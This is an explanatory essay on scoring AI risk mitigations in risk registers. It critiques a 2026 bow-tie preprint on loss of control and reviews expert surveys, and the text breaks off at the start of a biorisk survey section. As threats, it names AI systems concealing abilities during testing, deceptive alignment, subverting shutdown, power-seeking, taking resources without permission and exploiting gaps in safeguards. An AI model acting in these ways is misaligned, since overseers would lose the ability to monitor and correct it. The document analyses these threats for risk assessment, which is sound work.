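# Scoring AI risk mitigations with expert surveys and failure-probability ranges

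## What a risk register records and where its failure scores come from

A risk register is a table of things that could go wrong. For each one, the assessor estimates how likely it is and how severe its effects would be, lists the measures in place against it, and works out how much risk remains. Hospitals, chemical plants and national governments keep such tables, and people who assess artificial intelligence (AI) have started to build them too. Assessors use them to compare threats, decide which measures should get more money, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

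In an established industry, much of the register is based on counts of past failures. An engineer can check the maintenance records of thousands of shut-off valves to see how often they stick. For many AI risks, nobody has such records. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that loss of control over AI systems is hard to measure because relevant historical data do not exist. The scores for such risks therefore come from expert surveys, percentages in published reports, and ranges the assessor picks.

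### The columns

The small register below covers one year of an imaginary company's AI service. Its figures are illustrative and come from no source.

| Threat | Base probability | Mitigation | Failure probability | Severity (1–10) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer tries to write malicious software with the model | 0.30 | Filter that blocks harmful requests | 0.20 | 6 | 0.06 chance of harm at severity 6 |
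| An AI agent tries to send confidential files outside the company | 0.10 | Human approval of outgoing messages | 0.30 | 4 | 0.03 chance of harm at severity 4 |
| The model conceals a dangerous ability during testing | 0.05 | Monitoring of the model's internal activity | 0.60 | 9 | 0.03 chance of harm at severity 9 |

A threat is an event or condition that could lead to harm. The base probability is the chance that the threat occurs before any listed mitigation acts. It means little without a time period, because 0.30 a year is very different from 0.30 by 2070. A mitigation is any measure meant to prevent a harmful event or limit its effects. Its failure probability is the chance that it does not work when the threat it is meant to stop occurs. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, or PFD, where the "demand" is the moment when the measure has to act. A fire door, for example,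 can fail on demand only if there is a fire.

Severity is usually a score on a scale. A 9 is worse than a 4, but it is 2.25 times as bad only if the assessor has defined the scale that way. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. In the first row, it is the base probability multiplied by the failure probability, 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, with the severity kept alongside. This follows the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI.

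Many assessors also multiply by severity to get a single figure for ranking. The three rows then score 0.36, 0.12 and 0.27, so the malicious software ranks first. If a second assessor thinks that monitoring would miss a concealed ability nine times in ten, the third row rises to 0.05 × 0.90 × 9 = 0.405 and ranks first instead. The company's priorities have changed only because one person's guess about one mitigation replaced another's, so the failure column deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

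### Words, bands and probabilities

Registers express these quantities in different ways. A qualitative register uses words such as "unlikely" and "severe", or colours such as amber. A quantitative one uses probabilities and, where possible, measured harm such as deaths or money lost. A semi-quantitative register assigns numbers to categories, such as a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 on scales of 1 to 5. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK government's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on one grid, with impact categories on one axis and probability bands on the other.

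Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers state a risk as a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", as a pair of words for probability and impact, or as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

A register that looks qualitative often has numbers behind its words. Someone had to decide where "unlikely" ends and "possible" begins, usually by writing down a band of percentages. Even where nobody wrote one down, the colours can imply numbers. If an assessor marks a threat red before mitigation and amber after it, she has judged that the mitigation works often enough to move the threat down one colour. That judgement implies a failure probability, but because she hasn't stated it, a colleague who disagrees has no figure to dispute. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of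 decision making*, lists the inadequacy of purely qualitative language about uncertainty among the problems that anyone gathering expert judgements must face.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores, though easy to compare and add up, can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and grids that combine likelihood with impact have further faults. Although replacing "weak" with 0.60 does not make the assessor better informed, it lets other people check her multiplication, ask where the 0.60 came from, and propose a different number.

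### Uncertainty from chance and from lack of knowledge

Suppose the filter in the first row fails on exactly one in five serious attempts. Even someone who knew that rate could not tell whether the filter would stop the next attempt. Statisticians call this uncertainty from chance aleatory. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, and it might be one in ten or one in two. They call this uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Running ten thousand realistic test attacks would reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but would not make the outcome of the next attempt any more predictable.

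The standard guide to handling such doubts is *Uncertainty: A Guide to Dealing with Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk and Policy Analysis*, a 1990 book by M. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion of Carnegie Mellon University. In the chapter *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, Morgan and Henrion (1990) contrast the flow rate of the Ohio River, which varies, with the American defence budget in 2050, about which people lack information. They also separate doubt about a quantity from doubt about the structure of a model. A toxicologist may be unsure how steep a straight line relating dose to harm should be, or whether the relation is a straight line at all. A risk register involves both kinds of doubt. A range can express doubt about whether a failure probability is 0.4 or 0.6, but widening the ranges does not address the structural doubt about whether it is right to multiply the probabilities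 together.

For AI, most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the missing historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers build them, which is by fitting billions of internal values to data, without a blueprint for predicting behaviour from design. Observing a model in the laboratory helps only partly, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

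An honest assessor therefore enters a range where she has no firm number and carries it through the calculation. In the third row, for example, if the base probability could lie between 0.02 and 0.10 and the failure probability between 0.40 and 0.80, the residual probability could be as low as 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 or as high as 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, a tenfold spread around the single figure of 0.03. Each extreme requires both inputs to be at the same end of their ranges, so the outer values may be less plausible than the middle. To account for this, the assessor turns each range into a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies them, stores the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results gives a median and an interval, commonly from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains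 90% of the results.

### Probability as a degree of belief

One objection to assigning a single base probability to an event that has never happened is that it is unclear what the number measures. There is no long series of worlds with advanced AI in which to count how many lost control of it.

Morgan and Henrion treat a probability as a person's degree of belief in an event, given everything that person knows. Their chapter on the sources of uncertainty opens with a line from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, "Probability does not exist", by which he meant that probability is not a property of things in the world. *Subjective degree of belief*, an explainer from Understanding Uncertainty, credits the idea to de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, who reached it independently, and acknowledges that it met hostility because it seems to allow any opinion at all. It does not, partly because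 a person's beliefs must be consistent with each other. An assessor who gives a filter a 70% chance of failing and a 50% chance of working has contradicted herself. A bookmaker could sell her a one-dollar bet on each outcome, for 70 cents and 50 cents, and keep 20 cents whether the filter failed or worked. Beliefs must also fit the evidence, which is harder to enforce when evidence is scarce.

On this view, a failure probability expresses a particular person's belief on a particular date. Two competent assessors can enter different values for the same mitigation without either miscalculating, and one assessor can revise a value after learning something new, even if the mitigation hasn't changed. A register that doesn't record whose belief a number expresses, and what information that belief was based on, omits part of the number's meaning.

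The practical advice in Morgan and Henrion's (1990) book follows from their own experience. In the *Preface*, they recall moving from physics, where no serious scientist reports a measurement without estimating its uncertainty, to policy analysis, where only a handful of colleagues did so. They thought this was backwards, since policy questions are far more uncertain than laboratory measurements. Their chapter *An Overview of Quantitative Policy Analysis* sets out "ten commandments" for good analysis, one of which is to be explicit about uncertainties. The full list, as reproduced in EpiX Analytics' *10 Golden Rules*, also includes identifying all significant assumptions, systematically testing how the result depends on its inputs, documenting clearly and completely, and submitting the work to peer review.

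Sometimes this work changes nothing, because the same decision would be best anywhere in the range. Morgan's slides in the International Risk Governance Council's *CRAG Symposium* (2018) list four conditions under which uncertainty should matter: when the decision maker's attitude to risk is important, when uncertain information from different sources has to be combined, when someone must decide whether to gather more information, and when errors in one direction have much worse consequences than errors in the other. A register of severe AI risks can easily meet all four. In particular, overrating a safeguard against catastrophe has much worse consequences than underrating it.

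### A worked example: the bow-tie preprint

An assessment posted on Preprints.org in June 2026, here called "the bow-tie preprint", applies this approach to loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It has not been peer reviewed. Its authors believe it is the first public assessment of the subject to put numbers on a whole bow-tie diagram. Such a diagram has threats on the left, the unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. Mitigations appear as barriers across the lines connecting them, with preventive barriers before the event and limiting barriers after it.

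The authors identify six threats and give each two or three preventive barriers. Every threat and barrier gets a lowest, a most likely and a highest probability. These three values define a triangular distribution, whose graph rises in a straight line to the most likely value and then falls in a straight line. Each barrier's range extends 0.10 either side of its most likely value. The table shows the left half of the diagram, and its last column is calculated from the most likely values.

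| Threat | Base probability (low, most likely, high) | Failure probabilities of the preventive barriers (most likely) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement by an AI system | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | Containment 0.60; limits on computing power 0.40; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Power-seeking and gathering of resources | 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 | Red-team tests and audits 0.50; international governance 0.55; limits on computing power 0.40 | 0.020 |
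| Deceptive alignment | 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | Corrigibility training 0.60; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Irreversible lock-in of an AI system's values | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 | Value updates and oversight 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; redundant kill switches 0.60; limits on computing power 0.40 | 0.022 |
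| Malicious misuse | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Access control and licensing 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

The third row shows how a path works. Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves as its developers wish during training and testing while it pursues other aims. The authors give this a 20% chance of arising by 2070. Three barriers could then prevent loss of control: training the system to accept correction (corrigibility), which fails with probability 0.60; inspecting its internal workings and monitoring it (0.50); and alignment techniques meant to keep working as systems grow more capable (0.45). Control is lost along this path only if deceptive alignment arises and all three barriers fail, so the authors multiply the probabilities: 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%. They add the six paths to get the total chance of loss of control, which is about 12.4% with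 the most likely values (arithmetic).

The inputs come from sources including a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and reports by the research institute RAND and by Gladstone AI, a firm that the US State Department commissioned to study AI risk. The authors note the source of each value, and in many of these notes they say that they found no direct quotation for the range and inferred it. They also state their main assumptions, including that barriers fail independently of one another and that the threats do not overlap. Few assessors disclose this much, and most criticisms of the result rely on these disclosures. The notes show, for example, that verbal ratings often accompany the failure probabilities: "medium" appears with 0.45 and 0.50, "medium-high" mostly with 0.55, and "high"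 with values from 0.60 to 0.70.

After 1,000 simulation runs, the authors report a median probability of loss of control of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval reflects uncertainty about the inputs. Each run calculates a probability and doesn't simulate whether control is lost, so the authors are wrong to write that the barriers avoid loss of control in about 87% of simulations.

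A second error affects the right half of the diagram, where six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to human extinction, have severities of 7 to 10 and two or three limiting barriers each. The authors report an expected severity of 1.85 on the ten-point scale and present it as the severity to expect if control is lost. But their formula already multiplies every consequence by the chance of losing control. Calculated from the middle values, the six consequences add up to about 14.1 before that multiplication and about 1.8 after it. The published 1.85 therefore includes the small chance of losing control, so it cannot support the authors' reading that harm would stay low to moderate once control was lost. The 14.1 exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds up the severities of consequences that could occur together.

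The paper presents its 12.8% estimate as somewhat reassuring because it agrees with earlier ones, such as Ord's 1 in 10 for this century and Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070. This agreement is weak support, since both figures also appear in the notes behind the paper's inputs. The width of the interval is harder to reconcile with the literature. It spans 3.1 percentage points, while Gladstone AI's range for loss of control over superintelligent systems, which the paper cites for comparison, runs from 10% to 80%. The paper's estimate concerns an unprecedented event more than four decades away, and it rests on inputs the paper describes as subjective and highly uncertain. The way the simulation combines these inputs partly explains the narrow interval, but a calculation can produce a narrow interval without anyone having the knowledge to justify it.

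## Defining what it means for a mitigation to fail

In the bow-tie preprint, red-team testing (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and safety audits have a failure probability of 0.50 against an AI system that seeks power and gathers resources. The 0.50 could mean that testers miss half of the dangerous faults, that half of all dangerous systems reach the public despite the tests, or that half of developers never run the tests.

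Different definitions of failure lead to different numbers. Suppose red-teaming finds 50% of dangerous faults and misses the rest, and developers fix 80% of the faults reported to them. Red-teaming then removes 40% of the faults and fails for the other 60%. If only half of developers use it, and faults are equally common at all developers, it removes 20% of faults across the industry and fails for 80%. An assessor could justify a failure probability of 0.50, 0.60 or 0.80 if she has not specified what the mitigation has to do, for whom, and when.

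### The clarity test

Under the clarity test, a register entry has a definite meaning if someone who knew the whole future could say whether the event it describes happened. In his 2018 slides, Morgan calls this the clairvoyant test and applies it to the retail price of gasoline in 2015. A clairvoyant couldn't give a single price without being told where the buyer fills up, at what time of year, and with what octane.

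Morgan and Henrion call this kind of problem linguistic imprecision. Their example is the statement that a river is wide, which surveying the river can't settle until someone decides how wide a river must be to count. Widening a probability range doesn't help either, because an assessor who replaces 0.50 with 0.40 to 0.60 has expressed doubt about one quantity, while her readers may have three different quantities in mind.

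For a mitigation, the clairvoyant needs to know the threat, the demand on the mitigation, the period, how fully the organisation has implemented it, and what counts as failure. The table adds these details one at a time to an entry for an imaginary company that runs an AI service.

| What the assessor adds | The entry now | What a clairvoyant would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Red-teaming fails: 50% | Against what? |
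| Threat | Red-teaming fails to stop an AI agent from taking computing resources without permission | When does the red team have to act? |
| Demand | A model that would take such resources comes up for release, and the company approves it | Which models, and over what period? |
| Period | The same, for each model that comes up for release in 2027 | How thorough is the testing, and can anyone block a release? |
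| Implementation | The same, after six testers have spent four weeks on the final version and reported to a safety chief who can block it | How would anyone know what a blocked model "would" have done? |
| Criterion of failure | The same, but "would take such resources" now means that the model does so at least once in a separate team's trial of 10,000 simulated tasks | Nothing |

The last row has to account for models the company blocks, because nobody sees how they would have behaved with customers. The separate team therefore runs its trial on every model, blocked or not, and keeps the results from the safety chief until she has decided. The failure probability is the chance that the company approves a model, given that the model takes resources in that trial.

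The more precise entry covers less than the company fears, because a model may behave well in simulated tasks and badly with customers. The assessor should record that gap as a separate doubt, since going back to the vague wording would only hide it. She also has to estimate the probability again, because the original 50% didn't refer to any specific outcome.

Of the five items, the state of implementation is perhaps the easiest to overlook, especially for measures that don't exist yet. The preprint gives limits on computing power a failure probability of 0.40. In their note on the first entry for these limits, the authors assume global enforcement, but also call it unlikely and say that this raises the failure probability. It is unclear whether the 0.40 describes limits that governments enforce or limits that they may never adopt. If it describes enforced limits, an assessor who gives enforcement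 an even chance would enter 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The limits appear on three of the six threat paths, so this change alone would raise the total chance of losing control from 12.4% to 16.8% (calculated from the most likely values), above the top of the published 90% interval, 14.4%.

### Facts, preferences and choices

Some numbers in a register should not have a probability distribution, however carefully the assessor words them. Morgan and Henrion reserve probabilities for empirical quantities, which someone could measure at least in principle, such as the share of dangerous models that pass a review. A value parameter expresses a preference, such as how much worse a death is than a power cut. A decision variable is something the decision maker controls, such as the number of testers. For both of these, the assessor should try several values and report how the result changes, which is called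 parametric analysis.

A clairvoyant could report how many dangerous models passed, but not how much a company's board ought to mind a leak of confidential files. If half the board rates the leak's severity 4 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a simulation that draws severities at random will produce an average near 6, which nobody on the board believes is right. The disagreement about values then looks like uncertainty about facts, and the board can't see whether the disagreement matters.

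Varying the severity shows whether a disagreement about it affects the ranking. In the imaginary company's register, the leak and the concealed dangerous ability each have a residual probability of 0.03. The concealed ability scores 0.27 at severity 9, while the leak scores 0.12 at severity 4 and 0.24 at severity 8. The order changes only if the board rates the leak above 9, so members don't need to agree on 4 or 8 to rank the two risks.

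The bow-tie preprint reports that consequence severities were drawn at random along with the probabilities, although its table gives each consequence a single score. Severity scores depend partly on empirical questions, such as how many people would die if infrastructure collapsed. They also depend on judgements about worth that random draws cannot settle, such as whether permanent domination by non-human values deserves a 9 when extinction gets a 10.

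The same quantity can also be a choice for one user and an uncertain event for another. Governments negotiating limits on computing power can choose whether to adopt them, so a register for those governments should show the risk with and without the limits. A small company has no say, so it can reasonably put a probability on whether the limits come into force.

### How process safety gives credit for a safeguard

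Engineers who protect fuel tanks and chemical plants have long had to decide what counts as a working safeguard. They commonly use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), in which the analyst estimates how often a dangerous sequence begins, multiplies that frequency by each qualifying safeguard's probability of failure on demand, and compares the result with a target. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, an operator fails to stop it one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

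The analyst can count only some of the safeguards on a site. According to the consultancy Primatech, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable, and one that qualifies in one scenario may not qualify in another. Ricketts (2025), in *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis*, cites industry guidance that, to be effective, a preventive barrier must work to the intended standard when needed and be able to stop the threat on its own. Ricketts also warns against giving barriers names as general as "design", which don't specify what is supposed to prevent the accident.

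In 2005 a petrol tank at the UK's Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the disaster, sets strict limits on which safeguards an analyst can credit. Occasional, ad hoc checks by staff get no credit, and regular checks need a formal procedure and someone to verify that they happen. Fire protection gets no credit against deaths from an explosion, because it can neither prevent the explosion nor shield people from it, though it may get some credit against environmental damage. An alarm that only detects an overflow is a partial layer of protection, because someone must also be able to stop the flow safely before the vapour ignites.

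Several AI barriers are partial in this sense. The preprint gives interpretability and monitoring a failure probability of 0.50, with a note that monitoring detects about half of deceptions. Detection prevents harm only if someone then acts correctly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical assumed probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action. If that figure applied to the people watching an AI system, the whole barrier would work with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and fail with probability 0.55. The 0.1 figure may well be optimistic for them, since a deceptive system could also dispute the alarm.

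Failure probabilities also differ greatly in size between the two fields. An operator with a failure probability of 0.1 cuts a risk tenfold. Automatic safety systems at the lowest integrity level in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, fail with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, so they cut the risk between tenfold and a hundredfold. The preprint's barrier ranges run from 0.30 to 0.80, with most likely values from 0.40 to 0.70, so a typical barrier cuts the risk by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5. Even the three barriers against runaway self-improvement have a combined failure probability of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.108, which makes them slightly weaker together than the single operator. By the same calculation, the barriers on the other five paths are weaker still.

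So the preprint assigns each barrier a high failure probability by the standards of process safety. But a high failure probability isn't necessarily cautious. A LOPA analyst would first ask whether a barrier such as a global treaty or a method for aligning superhuman systems exists and whether anyone can audit it. If not, she would give it no credit, which amounts to a failure probability of 1.

Failure on demand suits measures needed only in rare events, such as a sprinkler. For control systems that run continuously or face frequent demands, HSE refers to failures per hour. Many AI safeguards are closer to this second kind. If a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests and a determined user tries 100 times, each time with the same chance, at least one request gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An entry of 0.01 is correct for a single request but greatly understates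 the chance that this user succeeds. The rate may also change. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an AI system can discover and exploit unknown ways for its safeguards to fail, so its failure probability changes over time in a way that a valve's does not.

LOPA has limits even in its own field. *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the basic method as giving an order-of-magnitude estimate. HSE (2016) slides describe it as poorly suited to complex systems, where failures often depend on one another. Both limits are reasons against copying its arithmetic for AI. All of the preprint's most likely failure probabilities become 1 when rounded to the nearest power of ten, so the method could not distinguish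 between the barriers. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend order-of-magnitude bands for AI risks that lack historical data.

Even experienced industries do not always define their terms. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to the regulator. Most contained some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. One company applied a single risk limit of one in a million to safety, environmental and financial harm, without stating the risk "of what, to what and from what". LOPA's rules for crediting a safeguard are still worth borrowing for AI, because they require an assessor to define the safeguard before scoring it.

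### Success entered as failure

A percentage attached to a safeguard may describe how often it works or how often it fails. A safeguard that works 45% of the time has a failure probability of 0.55. In five rows, the bow-tie preprint lists a percentage as a failure probability even though its own notes describe that percentage as a success rate.

| Barrier | What the note credits it with | Failure probability in the preprint | Complement |
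|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and licensing | Prevents about 45% of proliferation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Redundant, decentralised infrastructure | Reduces cascade failures by about 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Human overrides | Mitigate about 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Automated monitoring of resource allocation | About 45% effective against sabotage | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cross-domain red teams and stress tests | Cover about 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

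Elsewhere the authors correctly use failure rates as failure probabilities. For hardware failsafes, they write that attackers bypass physical controls about 65% of the time, and they set the failure probability at 0.65. Where the figure is 50%, swapping the success rate for the failure rate doesn't change the number, because monitoring that detects half of deceptions also misses half.

Correcting the five rows changes the totals little. Access control is the only corrected row on the left side of the diagram, so the chance of losing control rises only from 12.4% to 13.0%. The corrections on the right side nearly cancel out, and the combined severity of the six consequences, before multiplying by the chance of losing control, falls from 14.06 to 14.01. Individual rows change more. Once control is lost, infrastructure collapse and resource shortages each become 22% more likely, while societal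 breakdown and cascading catastrophes become 18% less likely (calculated from the most likely values).

The totals barely change because every figure is close to 0.5. For a safeguard that works 90% of the time, the same mistake would change the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.90, making the best measure in the register look like one of the worst.

The notes also rate these barriers "medium" or "medium-high" for failure, so a more charitable reading is that the authors chose the values to match those ratings and worded the percentages carelessly. In that case the notes need correcting and the values could stand. Taking the complement also assumes that the original claim is about how often failures happen. "Reduces cascade failures by 45%" gives a failure probability of 0.55 only if the measure stops 45% of cascades completely. If every cascade still happens but does 45% less damage, the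 reduction belongs in the severity column.

An assessor can catch most swaps between failure and success rates by writing each entry as a full sentence, such as "out of 100 attempts to obtain the model without a licence, 55 succeed", and recording the mitigation's success rate beside its failure rate. The two rates must add up to 1.

### Counting the same precautions twice

The preprint's notes also cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. They use it to support both the 0.15 base probability of runaway self-improvement and the 0.45 probability that scalable alignment techniques fail, although Ord was estimating neither.

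In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord describes the figures in his book as "best guess probabilities for the existential risk over the next 100 years". By existential risk he means human extinction and other ways humanity could permanently lose its potential. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore covers a different event and a longer period than loss of control by 2070. He also says he rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so the estimate is too coarse to support a choice between 0.10 and 0.15.

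The talk also indicates that the estimate already includes precautions. When Ord considers how the overall AI risk has changed since the book, he counts better governance as good and racing between companies as bad. Better governance could lower the estimate only if the estimate took precautions into account. In the book, Ord explicitly allows for people making serious efforts to reduce growing risks, and writes that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

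Suppose a dangerous AI system has a 25% chance of arising, and society's precautions have a 40% chance of failing against it. The overall risk is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. If an assessor finds the 0.10 in a book, uses it as the base probability and multiplies it by 0.40 again, she gets 0.04. This counts the same precautions twice and understates the risk by a factor of 2.5.

She cannot recover the missing inputs from the overall figure either. An overall risk of 0.10 could come from a threat probability of 0.20 and a failure probability of 0.50, or from a threat probability of 0.50 and a failure probability of 0.20. Better barriers could help more in the first case, because in the second the existing barriers already stop most of the danger. The survey median of a 10% chance of catastrophe, also cited for the alignment techniques, has the same problem because it too is an estimate of the overall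 outcome.

It is hard to say how much this distorts the preprint's result. The note on runaway self-improvement also derives roughly 15% from survey answers about when advanced AI will arrive, so Ord's figure may have had little influence on the value. If the 0.15 already included all three barriers on that path, the path's contribution should stay at 15%, and multiplying by the barriers again wrongly cuts it to 1.6%. If it included only some of them, the correct contribution is between 1.6% and 15%.

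*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows an analyst to claim a given risk reduction only once and requires them to decide where it belongs. For an AI register, this means checking which precautions each borrowed probability assumes. An estimate that assumes none can serve as a base probability. One that already includes precautions, as Ord's does, should instead be compared with the final result, provided that it covers the same event and period and hasn't also influenced the inputs.

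## What existing AI expert surveys can and cannot say about a mitigation

An assessor who has no failure records for an AI safeguard will usually turn to expert surveys next. These contain plenty of percentages, but to fill in the failure column she needs the probability that a particular mitigation fails against a particular threat. The best-known AI surveys mostly cover other questions, and what she can take from their results depends on what those questions were.

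### Agreement that a measure is effective

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take, from safety drills to filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful bias. The scale had five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and experts could also choose "I don't know" or "not feasible".

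The paper singles out three measures that drew high agreement and that experts often included among their ten preferred measures. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70% to 86% agreed for risk assessments before a model's release, and 62% to 87% agreed for third-party audits before release. Whistleblower protections and outside reviews of a company's testing procedure also passed 60% in every risk area.

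When 60% of experts agree that a measure is effective, the 60% is the share of experts who agree, not the measure's chance of working. An expert who thinks the measure is nearly perfect counts the same as one who thinks it is barely worth having. For example, two panels of 100 experts might rate audits. On the first, 60 experts believe audits stop 90% of dangerous releases and 40 believe they stop 50%. On the second, 60 believe audits stop 20% and 40 believe they stop 5%. If the more optimistic 60 on each panel call audits effective, both panels report 60% agreement. But the experts' average estimate of the probability that audits fail to stop a dangerous release is 0.26 on the first panel and 0.86 on the second.

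This can happen because nobody told the experts how large a reduction counts as effective. An earlier stage of the same project came closer to asking about size. Fifteen workshop participants rated a preliminary list of 37 measures by how effective each was likely to be over the next five years. No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority, even though the instructions allowed that rating for measures that would not remove all the risk on their own.

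Experts in the main survey also had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Their ratings therefore apply to measures under favourable conditions, but a register has to describe the measure a company actually has in place. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may have led to overestimates of some measures' practical effect.

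Another mismatch is in what "reducing risk" means. The survey, like ISO/IEC Guide 51, counted severity as part of risk, so an expert could agree that a measure was effective because it would shorten a power cut, even if it would never prevent one. Incident reporting, which had the highest agreement, fits the failure column poorly because it mostly helps people prevent the next incident. Nothing in the survey suggests that it would stop 91% of attacks under way.

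The feasibility results are just as easy to misread. At least 91% of experts reportedly considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible". An expert can also think a company could build a filter but expect it to fail most of the time.

The experts' written comments are more useful to an assessor than the percentages. Several pointed out that determined users can get around the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Others noted that bad actors could wait for a staged release to finish, or that further training might restore knowledge that developers had removed from a model. Each comment describes a way for a mitigation to fail, which the assessor can include in her definition of failure and later ask experts to assign a probability.

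Agreement that input and output filtering works ranged from 51% to 84% across risk areas. This variation is a reason to estimate each pairing of threat and mitigation separately, although it doesn't measure how much better filters work against one threat than another. The bow-tie preprint, however, gives limits on computing power the same value, 0.40, on three different threat paths.

### Severity under two policy scenarios

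A survey that compares a world with mitigation to one without it looks more promising. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

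Each expert rated only those of the 24 listed risks that she said she knew about. For each, she divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad she expected the harm to be over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

She did this under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks. The last column is calculated from the published figures and rounded to one decimal place because some of them are whole percentages.

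| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 0.6 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 0.4 |

The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, and none fell below 5%.

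The values in the last column describe an unspecified package of policies, so they are not failure probabilities for single barriers, although they fall within the range that the bow-tie preprint uses for those. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario brief to avoid anchoring the experts on particular figures, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different packages. Business as usual includes whatever companies and governments were already doing, so it isn't a world without mitigations. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones anyone should adopt, or how easy each risk would be to reduce.

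Even comparisons between risks are uncertain. The probability of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, one of the largest falls in the study. The study offers three possible explanations: experts may find such risks easier to mitigate, some mitigation may already be under way, or a risk with a high starting value may have more room to fall. Its design can't distinguish between them.

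An assessor can still use the results to question her own totals. The experts' probability of catastrophe from AI misalignment fell from 17% to 9%, so they thought roughly half of it would remain. In the preprint, the three barriers against deceptive alignment leave only 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the original probability. The two figures concern different outcomes and periods, and the preprint's barriers may be more ambitious than the measures the experts pictured when they read "pragmatic". Replacing 0.135 with 0.5 would therefore be a mistake, but the preprint should explain why it expects its barriers to do so much better.

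### Risk with and without named safeguards

Of these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to giving a failure probability. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that probability would change because of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

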